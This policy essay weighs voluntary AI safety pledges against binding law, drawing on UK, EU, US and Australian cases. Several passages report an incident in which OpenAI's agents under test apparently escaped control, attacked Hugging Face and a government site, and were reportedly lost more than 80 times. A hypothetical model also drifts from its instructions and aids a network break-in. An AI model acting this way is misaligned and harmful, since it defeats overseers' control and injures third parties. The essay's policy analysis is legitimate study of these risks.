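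Some indicators also measure agreement with the institute as much as safety. One records whether a company endorsed a call to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and another records whether the company answered the institute's survey. Others cover military contracts and user privacy, which matter but have little to do with whether a laboratory could lose control of a model. A company's overall grade is therefore weak evidence of how likely it is to cause a catastrophe.

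The experts' most serious charge is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. This charge does not depend on the grades, and anyone can test it by comparing old and new versions of the companies' frameworks. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the changes as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting alternative.

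### Rewriting the frameworks

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework*, which covers severe harm, meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A clause in the new version lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, and conclude that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These are real limits, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism at the time.

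The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* similarly stated that some safeguards could be expected to protect society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". The institute's experts concluded that the company had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions. The April 2026 version, however, raised the standard of security against insiders and well-funded criminals. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of that version, describes it as an improvement overall but finds that it still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

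Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy caused the most argument, partly because other companies had modelled their frameworks on the policy. The first version, published in September 2023, committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that commitment.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, points out that Anthropic's earlier commitments already allowed exceptions. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second also let it lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Both versions started from strong future safeguards, which Anthropic could relax if rivals did not match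 them. Version 3.0 starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will add to if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic's reasoning closely follows the race game. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic therefore lists the safeguards it thinks the whole industry needs but says it cannot commit to following them alone. It still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, either when it is clearly ahead of every competitor or when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures.

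Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Some safeguards envisaged in the old policy for later models might be impossible without government help, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Williams and Freund mention that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could force an expensive delay.

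Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic was unlikely to keep. They note that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard and now publishes regular risk reports, which also cover some models it uses only internally. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without adopting the new disclosures.

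By Anthropic's own account, the safeguards it kept came at a reasonable cost, and it gave up a promise to do expensive things later whatever its rivals did. This fits a pattern that the race game would predict. Even the safeguards it kept had become a little narrower. In May 2025, the month it first switched on its stricter protections, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that those protections had to stop, according to the policy's change log. It argued that so few employees could steal a model that they made little difference to the risk.

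Companies attach the same conditions to what they offer now. By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify, and neither offered to go first. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposed a starting point for safety standards that laboratories would share. None of this proves bad faith, since a company that wanted to be careful but feared being the only one would make the same offer.

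### The case for promises

Defenders of voluntary commitments can point to what companies did before any law required it. Anthropic's policy led it to build filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it began using the filters in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU later drew on these frameworks when they began requiring developers to publish their own. In the UK, AISI can test unreleased models because developers trust it, and some defenders fear that it would lose that access if a law were passed.

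A company can also correct a promise faster than a parliament can amend a statute. Anthropic's 2023 policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a trigger for stricter safeguards. A year later the company decided that the level it had chosen did not justify those safeguards, and began treating it as a reason for more testing instead. If a legislature had copied the original threshold into law, developers might have spent years meeting a requirement that Anthropic itself had abandoned. Wang and colleagues, though critical, accept that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and aim at something other than avoiding legal trouble.

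Voluntary commitments are easy to revise, which is valuable while everyone is still learning, but this makes it hard to tell a correction from a retreat. The company that benefits from a looser rule also decides whether experience supports it. Anthropic, for example, described its changes in both 2024 and 2026 as lessons from experience.

OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is better evidence for the defenders. The company had just dealt with the Hugging Face intrusion and had early signs that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the highest level of cyber capability in its framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold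 for longer. It also introduced monitoring that uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach the highest level, "Critical", and so needed stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

In the simple race game, no company would accept delays while its rivals kept working. OpenAI did, at what it called "great cost and delays", which suggests that reputation, fear of another accident or real concern can sometimes outweigh the advantage of speed. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said the measures were part of a broader tightening of standards and not simply a reaction to the breach.

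Still, the pause followed an attack on another company. Before the attack, OpenAI had not monitored every training and testing run in which models could use tools, and afterwards it alone decided when work could resume. The episode shows that a developer may act responsibly after a serious warning, but critics of voluntary commitments want some assurance that it will do so before one.

### What a legal duty would change

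A law could most easily deal with companies that make no safety commitments. DeepSeek has no safety framework and faces no penalty for lacking one, but a statute could require one from every frontier developer under its jurisdiction. Such duties need not replace companies' own policies. OpenAI (2026) kept its existing framework, including practices that go further than the law, when it published a separate document showing how it meets the new Californian and European requirements.

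Legal duties would also help outsiders learn what companies keep secret. A company can't publish every detail of how it protects its model weights without helping thieves, so outsiders have to take its word. An inspector with a legal right of access could check the protections in confidence. A reporting deadline would have made it harder for OpenAI to wait until September to tell Australia about a breach in June.

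Whether a law would stop companies weakening their standards depends on who sets those standards. If the law only requires a developer to publish a framework and follow it, the developer can lower its standards by publishing a weaker one. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models goes a little further by requiring signatories to adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework (METR, 2025). That gives a regulator some basis for objecting when a company weakens its framework, though lawyers could argue at length about what the phrase requires.

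A shared legal duty would also weaken the argument for clauses that let a company relax its commitments because of what rivals do. If the same duty bound OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, none could cite the others as a reason to relax, though each could still cite a competitor in a country with no such law.

Other failures would persist even with legislation. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, but that does not prove they would help someone build a weapon. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. A regulator would face the same uncertainty. A statute could, however, decide who bears the burden of proof, for instance by requiring safeguards until a developer shows that they are unnecessary. Anthropic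 says it already does something like this voluntarily.

If Anthropic had reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold in its own voluntary policy, a company facing fines or a forced delay under a law would have even more reason. Such a law would therefore need people outside the company to run the tests, or at least to check them.

A law also cannot require safeguards that nobody knows how to build. RAND, an American research institute, has described a security standard meant to protect model weights from the most capable state hackers, and Anthropic cites RAND's conclusion that meeting it is "currently not possible". Parliament could still forbid companies to build models that need this protection.

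Simple mistakes, such as the faulty test design behind the Hugging Face intrusion, are even harder to legislate against. A legal duty to isolate and monitor internal tests might have stopped the attack sooner, but only if its drafters had foreseen that such tests could be dangerous. Liability for the damage would not require that foresight, because it would apply however the accident happened.

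## Why critics doubt existing law and sector regulators

Weak company promises would matter less if regulators already had the powers to control dangerous AI. Premise 3 is the critics' claim that regulators lack these powers. The UK is a good test of this claim because its government explained at length why it chose to rely on existing regulators.

### How the regulator-led approach works

In its white paper of March 2023, the UK Government set out five principles for AI, from safety to contestability (the chance to challenge a harmful decision). It proposed no new statute or regulator. Each existing regulator would interpret the principles for its own sector and apply them using the powers it already had. Ministers expected to add a legal duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles, unless monitoring showed the system worked without one. More than three years later, regulators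 still have no such duty.

Ministers wanted to regulate what people do with AI rather than AI itself, because the same technology can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Software that spots scratches on machinery poses little risk even in a power station, and a clothes shop's chatbot needs lighter rules than one that helps diagnose patients. Regulators would also consider the harm of not using AI, such as a diagnosis that a hospital might miss without it.

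A central team in government would keep a register of AI risks across the economy and look for dangers that fell between regulators. The Government named existential risks and biological threats among these dangers, but it did not plan to give anyone a new power to prevent them.

Some critics of the approach acknowledge its strengths. Roberts and Floridi (2023), in *AI regulation in the UK*, called for stronger protections but agreed that it would be inefficient for one regulator to check a medical device and another to check the AI inside it. Someone who has spent years investigating faulty insulin pumps knows more about how they hurt people than a general AI inspector would.

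Relying on existing regulators can also avoid duplicate rules. The Government gave the example of a hypothetical insurer that uses AI to set prices. The insurer may already have to comply with data protection, equality, consumer and financial services law, so a separate AI statute might add more paperwork than protection.

Existing law can bind companies even when it doesn't mention AI. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, relies on a rule called the Consumer Duty. The law firm Linklaters explains that this duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which could discourage them from using AI that discriminates against vulnerable people. A rule about outcomes also stays useful as technology changes, because the FCA can apply it to an AI agent as easily as to a simple chatbot, without waiting for parliament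 to define either.

### One fault in three settings

A bank, a hospital and a criminal could all use the same general-purpose model, whose single fault is that, in very long conversations, it stops following instructions it received at the start.

Suppose a bank uses an AI developer's model to answer customers' questions about borrowing, and has instructed it never to suggest a loan to anyone who mentions trouble with debt. In long conversations, the model suggests one anyway. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can learn of this from complaints, demand the bank's records, and make the bank withdraw the assistant and compensate its customers. For those customers, existing law works well. But the FCA supervises the bank and not the developer, so it has to rely on the bank to ask the developer for a fix, even though other banks may be using the same model.

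British financial regulators do have one way to supervise a supplier directly. The Treasury can designate a company as a "critical third party" if its failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. It designated the first four in July 2026, the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. They must undergo resilience tests, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Claims Journal's *UK to Regulate Cloud Service Providers Microsoft, Google And Others* (2026).

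The Treasury designated five more companies in November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine, and the oversight covers only specific services that each company provides to finance. The scheme is also mainly meant to keep services running, and a model that gives bad advice while running perfectly is a different kind of failure.

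The gap matters because banks buy so much of their AI from outside suppliers. A Bank of England and FCA survey found third-party AI in 53 per cent of financial firms' "high-materiality" systems, according to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026).

The hospital has bought a tool, built on the same model, that advises patients about their medicines. The tool's maker has instructed it never to suggest a dose for a child without knowing the child's weight, but it does so in long conversations. If the tool counts as a medical device, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) can investigate and order it off the market. The MHRA published a plan for AI in medical devices in 2022, before the white paper, and has the medical knowledge to judge how dangerous the error is. However, it would deal with the tool's maker, which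 may be a small firm that rents the model and cannot see how the developer trained it. The MHRA has no particular reason to know that a bank had the same problem a month earlier.

Suppose a criminal wants to break into a haulage company's network and asks an AI model for help. The developer has instructed the model to refuse such requests, but after a long enough conversation it helps. The police can pursue the criminal if they can identify him and he lives somewhere they can arrest him. If the attack exposes personal data, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, can investigate whether the haulage company protected it properly. No regulator is responsible for investigating why the model helped. AISI might have found the fault in testing, but only if the developer had given it access, and it couldn't have ordered the developer to fix the fault.

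In the bank and hospital cases, the developer has a commercial reason to act even without a regulator's order, because both customers could go elsewhere. The haulage company isn't a customer and may never learn which model the attacker used. Commercial pressure is therefore weakest in the case where no regulator is responsible, which is also the case most like the catastrophes that worry critics.

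The Government anticipated much of this in its white paper. It described how a defect in one foundation model could quickly affect every product built on it, and conceded that language models are unlikely to be "directly 'caught'" by any single regulator. It still thought it was too early to act, because new rules might discourage innovation and adoption. It suggested that parliament might one day require developers to report models above a certain size, a requirement similar to the compute thresholds that American states later adopted.

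### Which gaps need a new law

Critics often list the weaknesses of the British system together, but a new statute is the remedy for only some of them.

Regulators lack expertise mostly because they lack money. The Government's research for the white paper found potential gaps in AI skills at many but not all regulators. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reports that several regulators told MPs that a shortage of resources held them back more than a shortage of powers. A minister could respond by hiring engineers for the ICO, without an AI bill.

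Better coordination might not need a bill either. Four British regulators, including the FCA and the ICO, already work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, and Roberts and Floridi suggested in 2023 that the forum should assess whether general-purpose models needed their own rules. In the example, the MHRA might have learned of the bank's problem from a shared database of AI incidents. But someone would still have to read the database, notice that the two faults had the same cause, and persuade the developer to correct it.

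Differences in regulators' powers are harder to fix. San Martin, a lawyer writing in the Law Gazette, warned in 2023 that enforcement powers vary between regulators and that some uses of AI could be left uncovered. For example, a witness told MPs and peers, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that education regulators have no explicit remit over the technology used in schools. Parliament could extend those regulators' remits by amending existing statutes. The "due regard" duty would not have extended them, because it would have required regulators to consider the five principles only within their existing remits.

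The strongest reason for new legislation is that regulators lack power over developers. More staff would not give the FCA the right to enter an AI laboratory, and regulators cannot gain a power that none of them has by cooperating more closely. Computer Weekly reported that the communications regulator Ofcom, the ICO and the equality regulator all lack the power to approve or refuse a new AI product in advance.

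Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, compared AI with medicines, which no developed country would leave without a dedicated regulator. The comparison supports the argument that a valuable industry can operate under strict supervision, but it is less useful as a design for AI law. The MHRA can approve a drug because its maker has tested it for a stated condition, whereas a general-purpose model has no single use to judge it against. An AI regulator would have to decide which dangers to test for, and it might miss an important one.

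### The Treasury Committee and finance

The regulator-led approach should work best in finance, because the FCA and the Bank of England have more money, expertise and legal power than most regulators and already supervise banks closely. The House of Commons Treasury Committee examined their handling of AI in 2025 and reported on 20 January 2026. It concluded that they were taking a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm.

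According to Linklaters, the committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how its rules on consumer protection and individual accountability apply to AI. It asked the FCA and the Bank to run AI-specific stress tests to see how firms would cope with a sudden shock, for example if many firms relied on similar models and all sold the same investments at once. It also asked the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud companies as critical third parties before the end of the year.

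The Treasury, the FCA and the Bank all rejected the phrase "wait and see", replying that their existing rules already applied to AI and that they would intervene in proportion to the risk (FIN, *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism*, 2026). Breeden's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) also rejected the phrase on the Bank's behalf, but agreed that AI would probably have broad and lasting effects on finance. The Treasury said it supported safe adoption, not adoption at any cost.

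Existing rules apply to AI in finance, so a bank that mistreats its customers through AI breaks the same rules as one that mistreats them through its staff. But this does not answer the committee's main complaints, which were that firms could not tell what those rules required of them and that nobody had tested what would happen if AI caused trouble across the whole market.

Financial firms preferred the existing position because, as they in effect told the inquiry's critics, AI guidance from the FCA adds to their obligations. They have to treat it as a rule, on top of the Consumer Duty and the existing regime that makes senior managers personally accountable. Linklaters also makes this argument, and adds that the sector-based approach has allowed firms to adopt AI rapidly. Rapid adoption is a benefit if the systems are sound, but it also increases the number of customers harmed if a widely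 used model has a fault.

In response to the inquiry, the Bank and the FCA agreed to take steps on AI risk, according to Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks*, and the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, conceded that the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent". The Treasury designated the four cloud companies within six months of the report. It had not designated a specialist AI developer by late November, so the part of the recommendation most relevant to frontier AI has not been carried out. The Treasury expects to designate only a small number of companies in total, whereas the EU named 19 under a similar scheme in November 2025.

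This record supports a limited version of premise 3. Existing financial law provides a way to regulate the developer, and the Treasury could use it now without a new AI act. But it would cover only the services a developer sells to financial firms, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not part of any such service.

### The Joint Committee on Human Rights

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses of parliament, looked at AI across the whole economy. Between July 2025 and September 2026, it took more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings. It heard about sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, software that profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people, and systems that flagged workers for discipline without good cause.

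The Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that UK law applies to AI mainly after it is deployed. Regulators have no power to test systems before release or to stop the release of any that pose an unacceptable risk. The committee also found that no single body coordinates AI regulation, although the Government promised central coordination in 2023.

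The committee asked for an AI bill that would place heavier duties on riskier systems and cover everyone in the supply chain, from the developer to the user. The bill would ban some uses, possibly including subliminal manipulation, and require prior approval for others that carry a high risk to human rights. Companies would have to check for such risks both when they design a system and when they use it. A single independent regulator would write codes of practice, receive complaints, monitor harms and punish offenders.

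Computer Weekly reported that regulators who gave evidence preferred a coordinating body to a single "super-regulator". They have an obvious interest in keeping their own responsibilities, but their argument is serious. If a new AI regulator took over the hospital's medicines tool from the MHRA, the regulatory system would lose the medical expertise that is its main strength. If both supervised the tool, its maker could receive conflicting orders. In 2023 the Government rejected a cross-sector AI regulator for much the same reason.

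The objection is weaker against a regulator that supervises only frontier developers, because no existing body would have to give anything up. The committee proposed a much wider scheme to protect people from biased decisions and invasions of privacy as well as extreme dangers. Its evidence about prisoners and deepfakes gives only weak support to claims about catastrophe. Its finding that no regulator can stop a dangerous release is equally relevant to both kinds of protection. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which identified its ten gaps in a separate inquiry, reached a similar view of AISI's lack of power.

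The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said that no country has an approach to AI that is fit for purpose. That includes the EU, despite its AI Act. If he is right, Britain's existing law is inadequate, but passing a comprehensive statute does not guarantee an adequate approach.

### When lawsuits deter

People harmed by AI can also go to court, and the fear of paying damages might make developers careful even without a regulator. In 2023 the UK Government decided it was too soon to settle who should be liable for AI. It worried that placing heavy liability on businesses would deter them from using AI, and that placing it on developers would hold back innovation.

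The economist Steven Shavell gave the standard account of when lawsuits can replace regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He identified four considerations:

- Lawsuits have an advantage when companies know more than regulators about the risks and the cost of reducing them, since each company can then choose its own precautions.
- They also tend to cost less to run, because courts act only when somebody suffers harm, while a regulator has to supervise careful and careless companies alike.
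- They deter too little when the harm could exceed what the company is able to pay.
- They also deter too little when the company might escape a suit, for example because victims cannot trace the harm or because it appears only years later.

Developers know more about their models than any regulator does, but this advantage is smaller than it looks, because OpenAI says it learned of its own agents' attack from Hugging Face. Relying on lawsuits instead of supervision also saves a modest amount of money, because only a handful of companies make frontier models. The saving is much larger when millions of drivers or thousands of factories create the risk.

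The most serious problem is that a developer may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion in harm, and a $0.5 billion precaution would remove the danger. The expected harm is $1 billion, so society gains $0.5 billion on average if the developer takes the precaution.

Now suppose the developer has assets of $20 billion. It cannot pay more than that, however much harm it causes, so its expected loss from lawsuits is 1 per cent of $20 billion, or $0.2 billion. The company will not spend $0.5 billion to avoid that loss, so it will skip a precaution that is clearly worth taking. It would need at least $50 billion in assets for the threat of a lawsuit to justify the expense.

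Even a company that could pay the full $100 billion might skip the precaution if it expected to escape liability. If victims had only a 40 per cent chance of winning, its expected loss would be $0.4 billion, still less than the precaution would cost. Their chance may be even lower after an attack with a cyberweapon or a biological weapon, because they would first have to show which model the attacker had used. If the attacker had downloaded an open-weight model, the developer would have no record of the attacker's conversation with the model.

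Some developers are much richer than the one in the example. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made more than $100 billion in profit in 2025, so the threat of a $100 billion judgment could influence its decisions. But a company's wealth depends partly on what investors expect it to earn, and a disaster could destroy that value just when the victims needed compensation. No company could pay for the damage caused by a pandemic, and if humans went extinct, nobody would be left to sue.

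One good reply from supporters of liability is to make insurance compulsory. An insurer that could cover the full $100 billion would charge about $1 billion for the risk and would lower the price if the developer took the precaution, so the developer would take it. But it would be difficult to find an insurer with enough money to cover the loss and enough knowledge of AI to set the price. Parliament would also have to pass a law requiring the insurance, and that law would itself be a binding rule.

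The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed the other in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which argues that courts should award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. Suppose the fault in the example also has a 20 per cent chance of causing a minor accident. If a court awarded an extra $4 billion for that accident, the developer's expected loss would rise by $0.8 billion, from $0.2 billion to $1 billion. That matches the expected harm to society, and the developer could afford to pay the damages.

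Weil's proposal makes good use of warnings such as the Hugging Face intrusion, but it depends on minor accidents coming first and on judges being able to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen. Judges would face the same disagreement among forecasters that troubles legislators, and would have to resolve it case by case.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion under state laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, neither of which was written for AI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the intrusion was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws and without proper oversight. Bonta also says OpenAI admitted to his office that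 it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. A spokesperson pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

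Bonta's suit counts against any claim that existing law cannot reach developers. He is suing the developer over an internal test with no deployer involved, and he wants a judge to order changes to how the company works. Florida had already sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June over alleged harm to ChatGPT's users. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the claims include negligence and strict liability, which can make a company owe damages even if it took reasonable care. British critics can still say that their own law applies mainly at deployment, as the Joint Committee found, but they can't assume the same of every country.

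The suit also shows the weaknesses of lawsuits. Bonta filed it four months after the attack, and he alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before it that its agents had escaped. A regulator with a right to inspect the tests might or might not have noticed those signs. Bonta had to rely on subpoenas, and he says OpenAI answered them with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

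*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that California is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, which would deter nobody in the industry. Counting each customer OpenAI had misled would produce a far larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices it objects to, which could matter more than the penalties.

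Part of his case is that OpenAI deceived the public by describing strict safeguards it did not have and by breaking its own internal policies. This gives voluntary commitments some legal weight, since a company may have to answer in court for a false promise about safety. But it also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a developer that had never described its safeguards would be harder to accuse of deception, however dangerous its tests.

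If Bonta wins, the judge may have to decide how OpenAI should isolate, monitor and stop its experiments. The judge would then be settling a safety regulator's questions for one company, using evidence from a past accident. Other developers might copy the changes to avoid a similar suit, but the order would not bind them. If OpenAI is right that every major laboratory has the same problem, California would have to sue each of them to get the same result.

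## Gap analysis before legislation: Australia from 2024 to 2026

California could sue OpenAI under statutes that predate AI, but a government may not know what its existing laws cover until someone checks. In 2025 Australia put off new AI rules until officials had reviewed the existing ones. Within a year an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website, and ministers were soon planning a law on frontier AI. Australia's experience is useful evidence on premise 4, the claim that the disadvantages of waiting outweigh what governments learn by it.

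### How a gap analysis works

The Productivity Commission, the Australian government's independent adviser on economic and social policy, sets out the method step by step in *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024).

Officials start with a particular use of AI and list the ways it could hurt people. They work out who can control each risk, since a developer decides how accurate a tool is but a user decides where to use it. Then they look for laws that already deal with the harm, such as those on consumer protection, privacy, discrimination and negligence. If those laws are adequate, the analysis stops. Otherwise, officials try to clarify or amend them, or give the regulator more money and training. They turn to a new law only if all of that fails and the law's benefits would exceed its costs.

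Suppose rental agents use AI to rank applicants for a flat, and the tool marks down those with foreign names. Discrimination law already forbids this, so parliament doesn't need to ban it again. But a rejected applicant may never learn that a program ranked her, so she may not know she has grounds to complain. Parliament can fill this gap with a small change to privacy law, and Australia is making a similar one. According to Neely (2026), in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, from 10 December 2026 organisations covered by the country's Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies when a program makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect someone.

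The commission wants officials to compare AI with what would happen without it, rather than with a world free of risk. They would compare a self-driving car with a competent human driver, for example. If staff at a remote clinic with no specialist miss 20 of every 100 cancers, and a diagnostic tool would miss 12, a regulator who looked only at the tool's 12 mistakes might ban it, and eight more patients would go undiagnosed.

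Governments like gap analysis because any resulting law addresses a known problem, and businesses avoid having to follow two sets of rules on the same subject. The commission also argued that a new AI act would give businesses less certainty than its supporters expected. Courts have already worked out what older laws mean, but they would have to interpret a new act from scratch, and a ruling on it in a competition case might not help a hospital understand its own obligations.

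One of Australia's reviews was *Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), by the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which regulates medicines and medical devices. The review examined the laws behind schemes such as aged care and Medicare, the public health insurance system, and found that they probably needed only minor changes. It suggested that economy-wide safeguards, such as the proposed mandatory guardrails, might help where there were gaps.

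### How Australia came to pause its guardrails

The Australian Government had opened a four-week consultation on those guardrails in September 2024. The industry minister, Ed Husic, said Australians wanted stronger protections on AI and the government had listened. The guardrails covered testing, transparency and accountability in high-risk settings, and ministers asked whether they should also apply to every general-purpose model. Ministers offered three ways to make the guardrails law: amending the rules sector by sector, passing a framework law with common definitions, or passing a single AI act for the whole economy.

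The commission ruled out the single act. It advised the government to wait and see how general-purpose models developed, and to deal with real risks as they emerged. It thought rules based on guesses about future uses would either miss the harms that mattered or hinder useful products.

In August 2025 the commission, which expected AI to raise growth substantially, went further in an interim report. The Gradient Institute's *Advanced AI Demands More than the Standard Regulatory Playbook* (2025) reproduces its three draft recommendations on AI:

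- Governments should complete their gap analyses, publish them and act on them, and should start any that they had not begun.
- They should consider AI-specific rules only as a last resort, where they could neither adapt existing law well enough nor write a rule that applied to every technology.
- Until the reviews were complete, the government should pause its work on the mandatory guardrails.

The commission wanted the reviews done "as soon as possible" but proposed no deadline, so one slow department could have delayed the guardrails for everyone. Its plan to hold the guardrails until the reviews were finished was also hard to reconcile with the previous month's health review, which had left any remaining gaps for the guardrails to fill.

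The government dropped the guardrails in 2025 and released its National AI Plan that December. Region (2026) reported that the government also scrapped a promised advisory body of AI experts after spending almost $200,000 searching for members. In April 2026 the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) still described established laws as the foundation for dealing with AI's risks.

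In *AI Safety Forum*, a speech from mid-2026, Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, defended the policy as "faster rules, applied by regulators who already understand their sectors". His point about speed was reasonable, but he also distinguished everyday harms from frontier risks. He warned that by the time the evidence of frontier risks was undeniable, it might be too late to get ahead of them.

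### What the critics said in 2025

The Gradient Institute, a non-profit research body, had no quarrel with gap analysis for ordinary technology, including older kinds of AI such as credit scoring. It complained that someone could replace "AI" in the commission's recommendations with a new form of transport and they would read just as well. In its view, the recommendations rested on three assumptions about the most advanced AI:

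- It will change slowly enough for reviews to keep up.
- Officials, regulators and courts understand it well enough to judge its risks.
- Governments can deal with most of its effects by looking at one use at a time.

The Gradient Institute tested these assumptions against the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*. The report said future progress could be anything from slow to extremely rapid. It also found that developers themselves understood little about how their models worked inside, and that people used general-purpose models for many tasks nobody had anticipated. A review of a model's known uses could therefore be out of date soon after officials finished it.

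The evidence on pace shows only that nobody knew how fast AI would improve. That is still a problem for the commission, because a pause is safe only if progress is slow. The point about understanding also counts against legislating now, since officials who know too little about AI to review the law may also know too little to write a good one. The institute seems to have accepted this. It wanted a national body to study advanced AI and advise the government, and did not ask for broad mandatory rules straight away.

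Australia set up something like that. According to Charlton, its AI Safety Institute began testing frontier models in its first month. The institute works with regulators but is not one itself. On this point, the government and one of its sharpest critics agreed more than the argument over the guardrails suggested.

Good Ancestors, an Australian charity that campaigns on catastrophic risks, surveyed 64 experts to gauge the gap. In the survey, the *AI Legislation Stress Test* that The Strategist reported, at least 78 per cent rated Australia's measures against each of five threats as inadequate.

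Good Ancestors reversed the usual order of a gap analysis by starting with a disaster and asking whether anything was in place to prevent it. Officials following the commission's method start with a use of AI, but a frontier model still in the laboratory may not have a use yet.

The survey's weakness is how its experts were selected. Nobody keeps a register of people who understand both AI and Australian law, so a random sample was impossible. The results therefore depend on whom the organisers approached and who agreed to answer, and people already worried about AI are probably more willing to take part. If experts who thought the measures inadequate were twice as likely to take part as those who disagreed, the true figure for the lowest-scoring threat would be about 64 per cent instead of 78. If they were four times as likely, it would be about 47 per cent.

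The experts also gave overall judgements without going through the statutes. Someone who knows how models fail may have only a vague idea of what negligence law requires. The survey is reasonable evidence that informed people saw a serious problem, but a minister could not draft an amendment from it, and it would not have met the commission's demand that a specific gap be identified.

Davis, Sacher and Santow (2025), of the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, proposed a middle course in *Submission to the Productivity Commission*. They wanted a quick gap analysis focused on the greatest risks, because reviewing all of Australian law would take too long and officials would learn little that they needed to know. At the same time, the government would continue with the guardrails in the form of a framework law. This law would set default definitions and rules,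 which parliament could depart from in other statutes where a sector needed something different.

They also thought the commission had treated benefits and harms unequally, because it put a dollar figure on what AI might add to the economy but not on what it might cost. Their example is Robodebt, an automated scheme that wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients. The government expected it to save $1.7 billion over five years and ended up paying out $2.4 billion. Davis and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme used a crude formula and not AI, but it shows how badly a cost-benefit analysis can go wrong when officials leave out the cost of failure.

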